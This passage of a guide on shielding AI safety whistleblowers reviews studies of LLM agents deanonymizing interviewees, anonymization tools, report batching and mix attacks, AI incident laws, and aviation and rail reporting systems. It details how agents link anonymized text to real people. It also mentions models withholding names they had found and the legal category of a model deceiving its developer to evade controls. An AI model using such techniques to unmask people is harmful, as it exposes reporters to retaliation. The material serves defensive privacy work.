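Much of the evidence on identifying people from what they say comes from interviews that the AI company Anthropic published in December 2025. An AI interviewer asked 1,250 professionals, 125 of them scientists, how they use AI at work, and Anthropic removed some identifying details before publication. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, found 24 interviews in which a scientist mentioned published work. An AI model with web search linked six of them to specific publications, and Li confirmed the matches by hand. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author. Each attempt took about four minutes and cost less than 50 cents.

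In a seventh case the model was just as confident, but Li rejected the match because the project was probably still under review. The search found papers by a largely overlapping group of authors, and Li expects identification to become more likely once the project's paper is out. A text that passes a test now can therefore fail it after related work is published. When Li reported the findings, Anthropic replied that the participants had agreed to the release of the raw transcripts and that its redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". A recipient who removes names should tell the reporter just as clearly whether this is a courtesy or a safeguard.

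Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists' interviews in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They judged that it identified nine people correctly and two wrongly, and it gave no name for the rest. Nobody has confirmed who the interviewees were, so both this count and Li's depend on the researchers' judgment.

Lermen and colleagues tested the agent on 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose identities were known because they had linked their LinkedIn pages. After the links and other direct identifiers were removed, the agent named 226 of the users (67 percent) correctly and 25 wrongly. Lermen and colleagues caution that the rate is probably lower for people trying to stay anonymous, because someone who publishes a link to their real name may also share other details more freely.

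*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) is the largest study of this kind and covers all 1,250 interviews. Li also worked on the January paper and on AURA. A first pass produced a confident candidate for 124 interviews, but in 60 of these the model had only found the published collection. Wen and Li accepted a match only if the same name came up in at least three of four runs, which left 43 interviews, or 3.4 percent of the total.

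Wen and Li then built 822 synthetic interviews from public information about people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names. Human judges could not distinguish them from real interviews and were right 49.3 percent of the time. The best five of fifteen model set-ups identified 47 to 48 percent of the people the synthetic interviews were based on. Three models named 15 to 28 percent without web search, using what they had learned in training. These rates apply to people with a public profile, and Wen and Li warn against reading them as estimates for the general population.

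### Why most interviews resisted

In the real collection, more than 96 percent of the interviews produced no verified match. An outsider can identify someone only if the details also appear somewhere public. In the synthetic interviews, models confidently and correctly named 51 percent of the professors on average, but only 6 percent of the actors. Wen and Li attribute the difference to public indexes, where a professor's university, field and publications together fit one person, while a film's credits list the whole cast. Some of the real interviewees had very common profiles, such as a freelance artist who makes 3D characters, and repeated searches could return different people. In *Textwash* (2022), a validation of an earlier anonymization program, small details combined with public information identified very famous people, but the texts identified nobody without such outside knowledge.

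Short texts also protect their authors. When Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users across film forums, they found, at a cautious setting, 3.1 percent of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1 percent of those who had mentioned ten or more. Li noticed a related effect in the interviews, where several scientists gave away little at first, but their answers to follow-up questions together made a project identifiable. A recipient who exchanges messages with a reporter should therefore test the answers together with the report.

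An outsider would probably find it harder to identify the author of a safety report than the scientist behind an account of a published paper, because the events in a safety report are rarely public. Many colleagues know the same facts, which protects the reporter from being identified by their employer.

### What remains after removing the names

Most anonymization software looks for names, places and dates. Wen and Li tested a standard program on 143 synthetic interviews whose interviewees at least one model had identified. Across twelve model set-ups, the average identification rate fell from 75.1 percent to 62.0 percent after the program masked the names, and 85.3 percent of the people were still identified by at least one model. The program changed only 0.42 percent of the characters, because the identifying details were mostly in ordinary wording, such as a job combined with a project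 and a time span. *RAT-Bench* (2026), a comparison of several anonymization tools, also found that none of them made the risk negligible and that the remaining risk often came from indirect details.

Wen and Li had more success with a small model that they trained on records of earlier identifications to mark the phrases that had revealed someone's identity. Deleting those phrases removed 2.64 percent of the text and lowered the average rate of successful identification to 35.1 percent. Replacing true details with false ones worked about as well, although several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors, and false details are unacceptable in a safety report anyway.

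A recipient may also want to hide a company's name, and the choice of method can matter as much there. In *Anonymization and Information Loss* (2025), a model could still name 67 percent of the firms after one masking method and 9 percent after another.

*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who already knows something about the person, which is closer to a manager's position. A program took three reworded facts from a medical note, used them to look for the same patient in a collection of notes without identifiers, and measured how much of the original information it could recover. It recovered 74 percent after a commercial Microsoft tool had removed the identifiers, compared with 85 percent when nobody had removed anything. An earlier workshop version of the paper put the figure for the tool at 89 percent.

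Xin and colleagues also tested differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect a program's output, enforced by adding random noise. They trained a language model on the notes, with and without noise, and had it write new ones. Noise cut the recoverable information from 48 percent to about 10 percent, even at the loosest privacy setting. But it also made the new notes nearly useless for answering medical exam questions. A model got 42 percent right with them, 69 percent with the original notes and 44 percent with no notes.

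Li and colleagues found the same when they applied a noisy word-replacement method to the 53 interviews. At the strictest setting, the search agents identified nobody, but none of the content that Li and colleagues checked for survived. At the loosest, 59 percent of it survived and the agents identified between four and ten people. AURA preserved more of the content and left fewer people identifiable. Differential privacy seems a poor fit for a single safety report, because it hides what any one person contributed, and here that contribution is the accusation.

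### An employer with a short list

An employer starts with a list of names, so it doesn't have to search the internet. The experiment closest to this situation comes from scientific publishing, where reviewers often judge papers without knowing who wrote them. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave language models a paper's title and abstract, along with the names of one true author and four experts on similar topics. The papers had appeared after the models were trained, and the models could not search the web.

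The best model ranked the true author first in 42 percent of cases. Twenty graduate researchers did so in 11 percent, which is worse than the 20 percent expected from guessing among five candidates. They judged only a hundred papers in total, and Gloire and Mitra concede that senior scientists might do better. The model's lead over guessing is therefore better evidence than its lead over the researchers. The model was also fairly good at shortening the list. When it kept only enough names to cover half of its confidence, it kept about two of the five, and the true author was among them in 62 percent of cases.

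The model's success depended on who the other candidates were. Its success rate rose to 69 percent when they came from unrelated fields. A second model succeeded only 37 percent of the time when the candidates' work was especially similar. In the example, the sixty people might include lawyers and marketing staff as well as engineers. If the report describes a test the way an engineer would, the employer can rule out most of the others. A reviewer should therefore check whether the wording suggests the writer's profession.

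None of these experiments used a safety report, and none gave the model a company's internal records. They show that a model can link a text without names to a person by what it discusses, but their percentages don't estimate a reporter's risk. An employer with detailed logs could do much better than these models. If many people knew the same facts and no log distinguishes them, the employer might do little better than guess.

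### When a passed test misleads

If a reviewer or a model fails to identify the author, the text may be safe or the attempt may have been weak. Xin and colleagues note that a poor score on their own measure proves that a method leaks, but a good score doesn't prove that it is safe. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, three models tried to identify the people in the same 53 rewritten interviews and succeeded with seven, four and none. A recipient who had used only the last model would have thought all 53 interviews safe. Li and colleagues recommend testing with several models, and the recipient can also try each one on invented reports whose authors she knows.

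A model may also find the author but not report the name. When Wen and Li instructed the models to protect people's privacy, the average success rate fell to 21.6 percent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored zero, although the right name had appeared in its search results for 62 percent of the interviews. Commercial models may decline requests to identify someone even without such an instruction, so the recipient should read what the model found during its search as well as its final answer.

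Wrong answers can also do harm. When the right name appeared in the search results but the model chose a different answer, it named a specific other person 82 percent of the time. Inside a company, that person would be a colleague who had nothing to do with the report. This complicates the ICO's advice to record the results of such tests, because the record would be a ranked list of suspects that the employer might obtain through a court. It is safer to delete the names and keep only the size of the set and the phrases that the recipient changed.

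## Delaying reports and releasing them in batches

The timing of a report can reveal its author even when no reviewer could trace the text. If the recipient asks the developer on Thursday about a result that went missing on Tuesday, the release manager will think of the people he spoke to on Tuesday. Waiting weakens this clue, and releasing several reports together can weaken it further, but the problem goes unfixed in the meantime.

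### Three dates

In the running example, the event is the meeting on Tuesday 10 March where the release manager dropped the failed result. The submission is the moment the reporter sends her account. The action is the recipient's first step that the developer notices, such as a request for test logs.

Delaying a report does little to hide the date of the event. The recipient usually has to tell the developer which release she is asking about, and the developer knows when it prepared that release. If the reporter generalizes the date, waiting helps a little, because "a release this year" covers more releases in September than in March.

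Delay can't hide the action from the developer, who receives the request, but it can keep the date of the action from revealing when the report was submitted. If the recipient always acts within two days, a request on Thursday means that the report arrived on Tuesday at the earliest. If she may take up to three months, the same request means only that the report arrived sometime in the previous three months.

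Delay can therefore hide only the date of submission. That date matters because the developer may know who was in touch with the recipient and when, for example from a log of websites that staff opened on work computers. Suppose one of the sixty people who worked on the release opened the recipient's site that Tuesday or Wednesday, and nine of them did so during the quarter. A prompt request leaves the developer with one candidate, while a request at the end of the quarter leaves it with nine. If nobody else among the sixty had opened the site, waiting would not have helped.

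The developer's own compliance team can't hide the date of submission from the developer, because the report arrives on the developer's premises. A reporter who uses that team has to delay the report herself, by writing it while her memory is fresh and sending it later. An outside recipient can hold the report for her, so it is safe even if she changes jobs or loses access to her notes.

### How a mix works

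Someone who watches every line in an electronic mail network can see a message arrive at a server and another leave a moment later, and conclude that they are the same. Chaum's *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (1981) proposed sending mail through a computer called a mix. The mix collects encrypted items of equal length, decrypts them and sends them on together in alphabetical order, which hides the order in which they arrived. It never processes an item twice, because an item that goes in twice and comes out twice is easy to recognize.

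A recipient of safety reports can do much of this by hand. She can put the reports into a common format of similar length and sort them by something unrelated to when they arrived. She should also avoid consecutive case numbers, which would reveal the order of arrival.

The recipient then has to decide when to release the reports she holds. *From a Trickle to a Flood* (Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson, 2002) compares several rules for timing releases. A timed mix sends out everything it holds at fixed intervals, like a recipient who releases reports on the first of each month. No report waits longer than a month, but a report may go out alone. A threshold mix waits until it holds a set number of messages, so no message goes out alone, but a message may wait indefinitely.

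Serjantov and colleagues recommend the threshold mix where anonymity matters more than speed, as for a spy in a hostile country, and the timed mix where speed is crucial and anonymity is a bonus. The two rules can also be combined. If the recipient releases reports when either the batch is full or the month ends, a report can still go out alone. If the recipient waits for both, every report goes out in a full batch, but the wait is longer.

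### The arithmetic of waiting

Suppose an outside recipient receives an average of one report a month, and the reports arrive independently. If the recipient releases them monthly, each report has a 37 percent chance (e⁻¹) of going out alone and only an 8 percent chance of going out with three or more others.

If she waits for a batch of four instead, the first report has to wait for three more, which takes three months on average. The second waits two months, the third one month and the fourth not at all, so the average over the four is 1.5 months. Serjantov and colleagues give the general formula

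average wait = (n − 1) / 2r

where n is the size of the batch and r the number of reports that arrive per month. The averages conceal some long waits. The first report has a one in eight chance of waiting more than five months.

Releasing reports every three months gives the same average wait of 1.5 months, and no report waits longer than three months. But 5 percent of reports would still go out alone, and about 42 percent would go out with fewer than three others.

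| Release rule | Average wait at one report a month | Chance of going out alone | Average wait at ten reports a month | Chance of going out alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every month | 0.5 months | 37% | 0.5 months | under 0.01% |
| Every three months | 1.5 months | 5% | 1.5 months | practically none |
| After four reports | 1.5 months | none | 4 to 5 days | none |

If a recipient gets ten reports a month and releases them in batches of four, the first report in a batch waits about nine days and the last goes out immediately. Batching then causes little delay, but a recipient who serves a single developer is unlikely to get that many reports.

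The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, requires the state's Attorney General to send the legislature a report each year, starting on 1 January 2027, with anonymized and aggregated information about what AI employees have reported. Even in a yearly batch, an employee's report could be the only one if few come in. If the Attorney General reviews an average of one a year, the chance of that is the same 37 percent.

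### Which other reports count

An observer can't read the messages entering a mix, so each one could be any of the messages that come out. Batching protects people who submit safety reports in the same way only if each report could have come from any of them. But the developer may learn what the reports allege, and the subject often shows which department a report came from.

Suppose a batch of four reports covers the missing test result, a blocked fire exit, unpaid overtime in the warehouse and a harassment case in sales. The developer can see from its log that four people opened the recipient's site that quarter: a tester, a security guard, a warehouse worker and a sales assistant. It can quickly match each person to a report, so the batch protects nobody. If all four reports had concerned release testing and all four visitors had worked on the release, the developer would have had a one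 in four chance of guessing who wrote any given report.

The rate r in the formula should therefore count only reports that could have come from the same group. If reports came evenly from all 3,000 employees at one a month, the sixty people who worked on the release would together write about one every fifty months. They probably report more often than others, because they see more that is worth reporting. But even if they wrote half of all reports, the first report in a batch of four from their group would wait an average of six months for the other three.

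Serjantov and colleagues also assume that every message in a batch has a different sender. If one employee wrote three of the four reports in a batch, the batch has only two authors. Someone who writes repeatedly may also become recognizable across batches. *Practical Traffic Analysis* (Mathewson and Dingledine, 2005) extended an attack in which someone who watches many batches learns whom a frequent sender regularly writes to. A developer could similarly note who was in touch with the recipient before each batch that contained a complaint about testing, and look for names that recur.

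The usual remedy for a mix is dummy messages. Chaum suggested that every participant send the same number of messages to each batch, adding meaningless ones where necessary. A recipient can't release dummy reports, because they would be false accusations, but she can collect dummy submissions. If everyone who works on releases fills in a short form on the first of each month, and nearly all write that they have nothing to report, the developer learns nothing from knowing who sent a form. All sixty remain candidates even if only one form contains a report, and nobody has to wait for a batch to fill. A developer that intends to punish reporters won't set this up voluntarily, so a regulator or auditor would have to require it.

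Releasing reports in batches is useful mainly against a developer that can see who contacts the recipient. If the developer can't, an irregular delay obscures the submission date just as well, and the recipient doesn't need a second report to form a batch.

### Filling a batch with false reports

An attacker can defeat a threshold mix by supplying all but one of the n messages in a batch. In this n−1 attack, he holds back the message he wants to trace until the mix is empty, then lets it in with n − 1 of his own. He recognizes his own messages when they come out, so the remaining one is his target. Serjantov and colleagues point out that he doesn't need to hold anything back if he can insert n − 1 messages between every two genuine ones.

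A manager can do the same to a recipient who is known to release reports in fours by sending her three invented reports as soon as each batch goes out. The next genuine report then completes the batch and is released the day it arrives, so the release date again reveals the submission date. An employee who writes to the recipient every week has the same effect unintentionally.

Pool mixes, which keep back a few messages at random, make the attack harder because the attacker can't be sure that the target message has been released. Serjantov and colleagues describe one that sends out 100 messages at a time and keeps 60. An attacker would have to send it about 500 messages before the expected number of genuine messages left inside fell below one. The scheme works poorly when there are few reports. Suppose a recipient gets one report a month and releases them four at a time. If she started keeping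 back two of every six she held, the average wait would rise from 1.5 to 3.5 months, and one report in nine would miss two releases in a row and wait at least eight extra months.

When only a few reports arrive each month, it seems better to require both a minimum number and a fixed release day. A manager can still fill the batch with fake reports, but he can't choose the day, so he learns only that the genuine report arrived since the last release. The recipient can also count a report toward the minimum only after she has checked it and found it credible.

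Another defence is a list of accepted writers. Chaum designed a roster of pseudonyms in which an authority checks each applicant but can't tell afterwards which pseudonym belongs to whom. With such a roster, a recipient could require reports from four different employees before releasing a batch. The developer could still ask loyal managers to apply, so the roster limits the number of false reports but doesn't rule them out.

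A recipient who may hold back reports at her discretion can also bury them. Serjantov and colleagues note that the freedom that lets an honest mix operator confuse an attacker also lets a dishonest one manipulate messages unnoticed. Chaum had the mix sign a receipt for each item, so that a sender could prove that the mix had failed to pass an item on. A recipient of safety reports can give each reporter a receipt and a latest release date. If the report has not been released by that date, the reporter knows to take it elsewhere.

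### Harm that continues during the wait

Delaying a report is riskier while the model is available to the public, because someone could use it to break into a network in the meantime. If the developer has already withdrawn the model, a report about its missing test result can wait for months with little risk. Suppose the chance of a serious attack is 2 percent a month until somebody corrects the problem. If one report arrives each month, waiting for a batch of four adds about 3 percentage points of risk per report on average, and 6 for the first report.

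The danger of waiting has to be weighed against the reporter's protection, which in the website log example meant that the developer had nine candidates instead of one. The two have no common unit, but one often clearly outweighs the other, especially when the other reports in the batch come from people who could not have written hers. In that case, waiting adds danger and protects nobody. The reporter and the public also bear different risks, so she may reasonably prefer to wait, while the people whose networks are at risk have no say.

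Some reports lose most of their value on a particular day. In the example, the executives approved the release on Friday 13 March, three days after the meeting. A report that reached them before Friday could have stopped the release, but no batching rule would have delivered the report in time, except by luck.

### Legal deadlines

Legislators have set deadlines for reporting AI incidents that are much shorter than the waits above. California's SB 53 gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to inform an appropriate authority, such as the police.

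New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is stricter. It will give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the state's Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. Illinois has also passed a law on advanced AI that covers incident reporting (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

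The European Union's deadlines are in a code of practice that explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the code's signatories and gives August 2026 as the start of enforcement. Developers that haven't signed must show in some other way that they comply.

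| Where | What happened | Time the developer has |
|---|---|---|
| California | Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, from 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
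| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

These deadlines apply only to developers, so a tester who learns of an incident can wait three months to report it without breaking any of these rules. The laws differ in how they protect employees from retaliation. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and Kodama and Chen add that an older California law protects any employee in the state who reports a violation of SB 53. The final RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

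The deadlines still limit how long some recipients can wait. An internal compliance team is part of the developer, so SB 53's 15-day deadline probably starts when the team learns of the incident, although the law doesn't define discovery. With a monthly release, half of all reports would wait longer than 15 days. The team can batch what it passes on to colleagues, but it can't hold an incident report until others arrive.

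Many safety reports don't involve an incident as SB 53 defines it. The term covers only deaths, injuries and similar harm from specified causes, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade its controls, outside a test meant to provoke this. A result missing from a release file doesn't qualify, so it doesn't start the 15-day period. It may still be a violation, because the law penalizes large developers that break their own published safety rules.

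An employee can also report a critical safety incident through California's public form. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes the form as confidential. By law, the form includes the date of the incident, so delaying the report doesn't hide when the incident happened. Cal OES must review reports from developers but isn't required to review those from the public.

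SB 53 also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal channel, send the reporter a monthly update on the investigation, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The quarterly schedule can batch the reports. The monthly updates can help identify the reporter, because each login to read one leaves another trace. She may be safer reading them from a private device, at irregular intervals, or not at all.

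### An urgent warning first, the details later

A reporter can send some information now and the rest later. The law lets developers report in stages too. In California they can file an amended report when they learn more, and under the EU code they send intermediate reports at least every four weeks and a final one within 60 days of resolving the incident. NASA's aviation reporting system also handles time-critical reports separately.

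The rule for a safety report could be to immediately send only what the recipient needs to prevent harm before the next batch, worded so that enough people could have written it that day, and to hold the rest. If nothing will get worse before the next batch, the whole report could wait.

The phrase "on that day" matters because knowledge spreads. After the release, sixty people could have known that the file lacked the result. On Wednesday 11 March, perhaps only the three testers from the meeting knew that it would. An accusation sent that morning has three possible authors, although the same words would fit sixty a month later. The reporter therefore has to make an urgent warning more general than a delayed one:

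> Before the company approves its next release, please check that the executives have the results of all dangerous-capability tests.

This accuses nobody, could have been written by anyone who worked on the release, and gives the recipient something to do before Friday. The release manager will still suspect the three testers he spoke to, but he learns much less if the recipient asks this question before every release. If the recipient only starts asking in the week of the meeting, the reporter has little protection from him.

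The details go into a later batch, worded so that they could have come from any of sixty people. The recipient should not mention the earlier warning when she raises them, because the developer might conclude that one person sent both. It would then know that the author had learned of the omission before Friday, which again leaves only three possible authors.

A warning can also be too general to count as a report. SB 53 protects an employee who has reasonable cause to believe that her information discloses a "specific and substantial danger" or a violation of the law. A polite request to check a file may not meet that standard. Kodama and Chen advise staff to consult a lawyer before disclosing anything, even internally, which is harder when they have three days rather than three months.

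Sometimes no wording is both general enough to protect the reporter and specific enough to be useful. In those cases, California's 24-hour rule offers a reasonable dividing line. If people could die or be seriously injured before the next batch is released, the recipient should ask the reporter for permission to use the necessary details and tell her how many people could have known them. If the danger is less immediate, the details can wait for the next batch or, in an escrow scheme, for a second report that matches the first.

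## How aviation, rail and health reporting systems remove identifying details

Organizations that collect safety reports in aviation, rail and health care have been removing identifying details for decades. Most of these reports describe mistakes and near misses rather than accusations against an employer, but the organizations face the same decisions about dates, places and small groups as a recipient of AI safety reports.

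The largest of these collections is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). NASA, the US space agency, runs it for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying and can fine pilots or suspend their certificates. The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain because its crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning anyone else.

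The FAA opened a reporting program in 1975 and received no reports for six months. Linda Connell, the departing director of the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), recalls in AOPA's 2018 profile of her, *Safety through confidentiality*, that the pilots' union told the FAA it could not receive the reports itself. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over the reports in April 1976.

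### One report through NASA's system

Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System*, mentions a crew that found an arrival chart showing an altitude of 2,000 feet instead of the correct 3,000. A pilot who wants to report such an error sends NASA a form, online or by post. The identification strip at the top of the form holds her name and contact details, and the rest holds her account.

NASA stamps the form with the date and time. Within five working days, two analysts with experience as pilots, controllers or mechanics read it and decide how urgent it is and whether it needs a full analysis, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. If the other pilot or the controller has also reported the event, the analysts combine the reports into one record, which gives them a second perspective and some corroboration. An analyst may phone the reporter to clarify the report.

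After the analysis, NASA returns the strip to the pilot and keeps no copy. The strip serves as a receipt, like the ones Chaum proposed for electronic mail. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can use it to avoid a fine or suspension by proving that she reported the event to NASA within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes, accidents or anyone whom the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. Because of the ten-day limit, the pilot can't delay her report to hide its timing, but NASA can wait before publishing anything.

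Once NASA returns the identification strip to the pilot, it no longer has the pilot's name, so nobody can force NASA to reveal it, but NASA also can't ask the pilot any more questions.

Before a report goes into the public database, an analyst deletes any details that could help identify the reporter or anyone else involved. Hooey describes this as case-by-case work that requires operational expertise. Analysts replace airport names with "ZZZ". The most revealing detail is usually the flight. An airline knows who was in the cockpit, so a report that fits only one flight may have just two possible authors. But a wrong altitude on a chart appears on every copy, so the analyst can remove the flight details and still describe the hazard.

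After a final check, NASA publishes the record and destroys the originals. In 2018 only about 7 percent of reports reached the public database. For the rest, NASA keeps a few broad categories, including the month, location, type of aircraft and reporter's job, according to Connell's *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (2017).

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. In February 2026 it received 8,846. Pilots at airlines and air taxi companies sent 4,695 of these, and dispatchers, the smallest group, sent 233. At 10,000 reports a month, a batch of four would fill in about 13 minutes, so NASA could pool reports without the long waits faced by a recipient who gets one a month.

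### Accidents, crimes and urgent hazards

NASA promises confidentiality, with two exceptions. It passes reports of crimes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board. Both kinds of report keep the reporter's name, and NASA asks people not to send them to ASRS.

These exceptions are fair only if reporters can tell in advance whether they apply. A pilot knows whether her plane has crashed, but an AI tester may need a lawyer to tell her whether leaving a failed result out of a file is a violation, let alone a crime. A recipient of AI safety reports who copied NASA's rule would have to define the exceptions clearly, or reporters would assume the exceptions applied to them and stay silent.

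NASA also removes identifying details from reports of urgent hazards, then promptly sends an alert to whoever can fix the problem. It issued 36 alerts in February 2026 and has issued more than 8,150 in total. Unlike the published accounts, an alert may name the place, because a warning about taxiway markings is useless without the name of the airport. In 2023 NASA sent an alert about such markings at Los Angeles airport, and an airport representative replied that the airport would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Naming the airport put the reporter at little risk, since any of the many crews who taxi there could have seen the markings.

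Connell counted 887 replies to alerts that NASA sent between 2007 and 2016:

| Reply | Share |
|---|---|
| Took action because of the alert | 21% |
| Started action because of the alert but had not finished | 12% |
| Had already started before the alert arrived | 15% |
| Disputed the facts | 21% |
| Had too little information to act | 13% |
| Other replies | 18% |

The 13 percent is a rough indication of how much is lost through general wording, but it doesn't separate details that NASA removed from details that the reporter never gave, and many alerts received no reply. Disputed facts are a separate problem, because NASA states on its *ASRS Database Online* page that it doesn't verify reports, and it can't ask the reporter to respond once it has returned the strip.

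### The claim of no breaches

The FAA wrote in 2021, "There has been no breach of confidentiality of the ASRS under NASA management." ASRS had received more than 1.8 million reports by then, so the lack of a reported breach is good evidence that NASA can handle names without leaking them, or at least that no leak has become known.

The statement doesn't rule out that someone has recognized a reporter from a published account. A captain who reads a report about his own flight may realize that his first officer wrote it. NASA would probably never hear of it, and it would not count as a breach, because NASA had released no name.

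The record also doesn't show that removing details protects reporters from their employers. In 2025, NASA's *Supporting Statement* estimated that ASRS would receive 126,000 reports a year, with 107,100 of them (85 percent) forwarded by airlines that had already collected them. Because the airline's reporting office has these reports before NASA does, NASA's editing can't be what protects the reporters from retaliation by their airline.

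The people who could punish a pilot for what she reports also have little reason to search for her. Except in cases of accidents and crimes, the FAA has promised not to ask NASA for reports that might reveal someone's identity and not to use reports for enforcement. Connell said that about 42 percent of reports have nothing to do with infractions. Many of the people who file the rest want to be able to prove that they wrote a report. The clean record shows that a recipient can keep names secret when the enforcer has agreed not to look for them. It is weak evidence that names would stay secret from an employer that searches its own door records and chat archives.

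### Close calls on American railroads

NASA runs a similar system for the Federal Railroad Administration, the Confidential Close Call Reporting System (C3RS). It receives about 4,000 reports a year and processes them in much the same way, but NASA sends a summary to a Peer Review Team at the railroad where the event happened, so the readers are closer to the reporter. The team may recommend changes to the company.

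According to NASA's *Confidentiality*, a guide for railroad staff, analysts remove the names of people and companies and generalize or delete dates, times, locations and related information. NASA illustrates this with an invented report in which a crew member writes that Train 123, going from NASA Ames to Kennedy Space Center, entered a 30-mile-per-hour speed restriction at milepost 100 at 32 miles per hour because he misjudged the braking distance.

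In the edited version, Train A goes from Station X to Station Y, and letters replace the speeds and the milepost. The analyst adds in brackets that the train was 2 miles per hour too fast, and keeps the misjudged braking distance because other crews can learn from it.

The bracketed note replaces the two speeds with the difference between them, so a reader can still tell how serious the event was. The tester in the running example could similarly write that the model exceeded the limit by 14 tasks, but this would protect her less, because many crews have presumably entered a restriction slightly too fast, while only one test at the company may have produced that result.

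A railroad that stores the speed of every train could still look for one that was exactly 2 miles per hour over a limit. C3RS reporters have a second protection, an agreement that the regulator, the railroad and the unions sign for each site. It protects reporters who meet its conditions from discipline by the railroad and enforcement by the regulator.

### Small groups in British aviation and rail

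Britain's aviation reporting system, CHIRP, has operated since 1982. It is an independent charity that also covers shipping. The Civil Aviation Authority, which funds its aviation work, describes it as "confidential (but not anonymous)" in *What is the Confidential Human Factors Incident Reporting Programme*. Only the staff member who handles a report knows who sent it. That person removes everything that could identify the reporter and agrees with the reporter on how to resolve the matter. An advisory board of industry volunteers reviews the edited version. When the case closes, CHIRP deletes the personal data and keeps the edited report to look for trends.

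CHIRP relies mainly on the reporter's consent to keep a text from revealing too much. According to CHIRP's *What we do*, staff take a concern to an outside body only if the reporter agrees, and publish it only if she agrees again. She may notice a risk of being identified that the staff have missed, but she may also be too worried about the hazard to judge that risk well.

CIRAS, which covers British rail, is more explicit about protecting people in small groups. A team from Strathclyde University set it up for the train operator ScotRail in 1996. A reporter speaks by phone to one of three analysts, who asks about her work as well as her concern. The analysts never include job titles in a report, and they mention a location only if enough people work there. If the reporter has already raised the matter at work, the analyst asks how she put it and words the report differently, according to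 CIRAS's *Protecting your identity*. CIRAS forwards photos as screenshots with new file names so that the company can't trace the originals.

If the analyst concludes that passing on a concern would expose the reporter, CIRAS doesn't pass it on, but tells the reporter and suggests other ways to raise it. CIRAS's *Who does our confidentiality protect* also rules out bullying complaints that could identify someone and concerns about an individual's use of drugs or alcohol, because CIRAS protects everyone in a report, including the people being criticized.

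CIRAS doesn't say how many people are "enough", so this is k-anonymity with an unstated k. A fixed number would be easier to check, but an analyst who has just spoken to the reporter can consider that a depot with forty staff has only two on the night shift. In the running example, CIRAS would probably keep the missing test result, since sixty people could have known about it, and leave out the meeting, which only three attended. It would also remove "the release manager", because only one person has that job title. The company would learn that the result was missing, but the report would no longer include the accusation that someone removed it.

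CIRAS keeps the reporter's contact details until the case closes, so it can pass on the company's questions and let her comment on the company's answer. NASA cannot do this once it has returned the strip. CIRAS's *How to respond to a report* tells companies not to speculate about who made a report or do anything designed to find out. A company that ignores this may lose a useful source of information, but it breaks only the guidance of a service it chose to join.

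REF's *Improved railway safety through the implementation of a confidential incident reporting*, a university's account of its research impact, says that CIRAS received 2,228 reports between 2008 and 2012. Forty-five percent led to tangible safety improvements, and about a third gave the company important information it didn't have. The university was presenting its own success, so the figures are probably generous. CIRAS's *Mitigating safety risk through confidential reporting* (2017) concedes that it is hard to say how far the reports have prevented accidents.

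### The written rule for American hospitals

US health care has the most detailed written standard for removing identifying details. Under a 2005 law, hospitals and other providers can send reports of errors and hazards to patient safety organizations, which analyze them and must by law keep them confidential. An organization that wants to release a report outside this protected system can first make it "nonidentifiable", and the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, gives two ways to do this.

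The first is expert judgment. Someone with suitable statistical knowledge must find that there is only a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify the provider or the reporter from the report, alone or combined with other reasonably available information. The expert must also document the analysis.

The second way is to remove a set list of details. The organization removes names, contact details, license numbers and similar identifiers of the reporter and the provider, and of their employers, colleagues and household members. It removes every location smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a postal code if more than 20,000 people live in that area. It keeps only the year of each date and removes any other unique number, characteristic or code. It must also not actually know of any way the intended recipient could still identify the person.

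The expert method suits a safety report better because its outcome depends on who will read the report. If the hospital itself is expected to be a recipient, the expert has to consider the hospital's staff schedules. Someone using the list could delete the date and names from the tester's draft but leave in that the release manager "told three of us", unless they recognize this as a unique characteristic. The list's advantage is that two people who apply it will mostly get the same result.

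The choice matters because nonidentifiable reports lose their legal protection when the organization discloses them. If the expert wrongly judges a report nonidentifiable, the law no longer restricts what readers do with it. When patient safety organizations share reports with each other, the protection continues, so they remove names, phone numbers and other direct identifiers but may leave in the town and the date. This resembles the arrangement in which the recipient gets a precise report and everyone else gets a general one.

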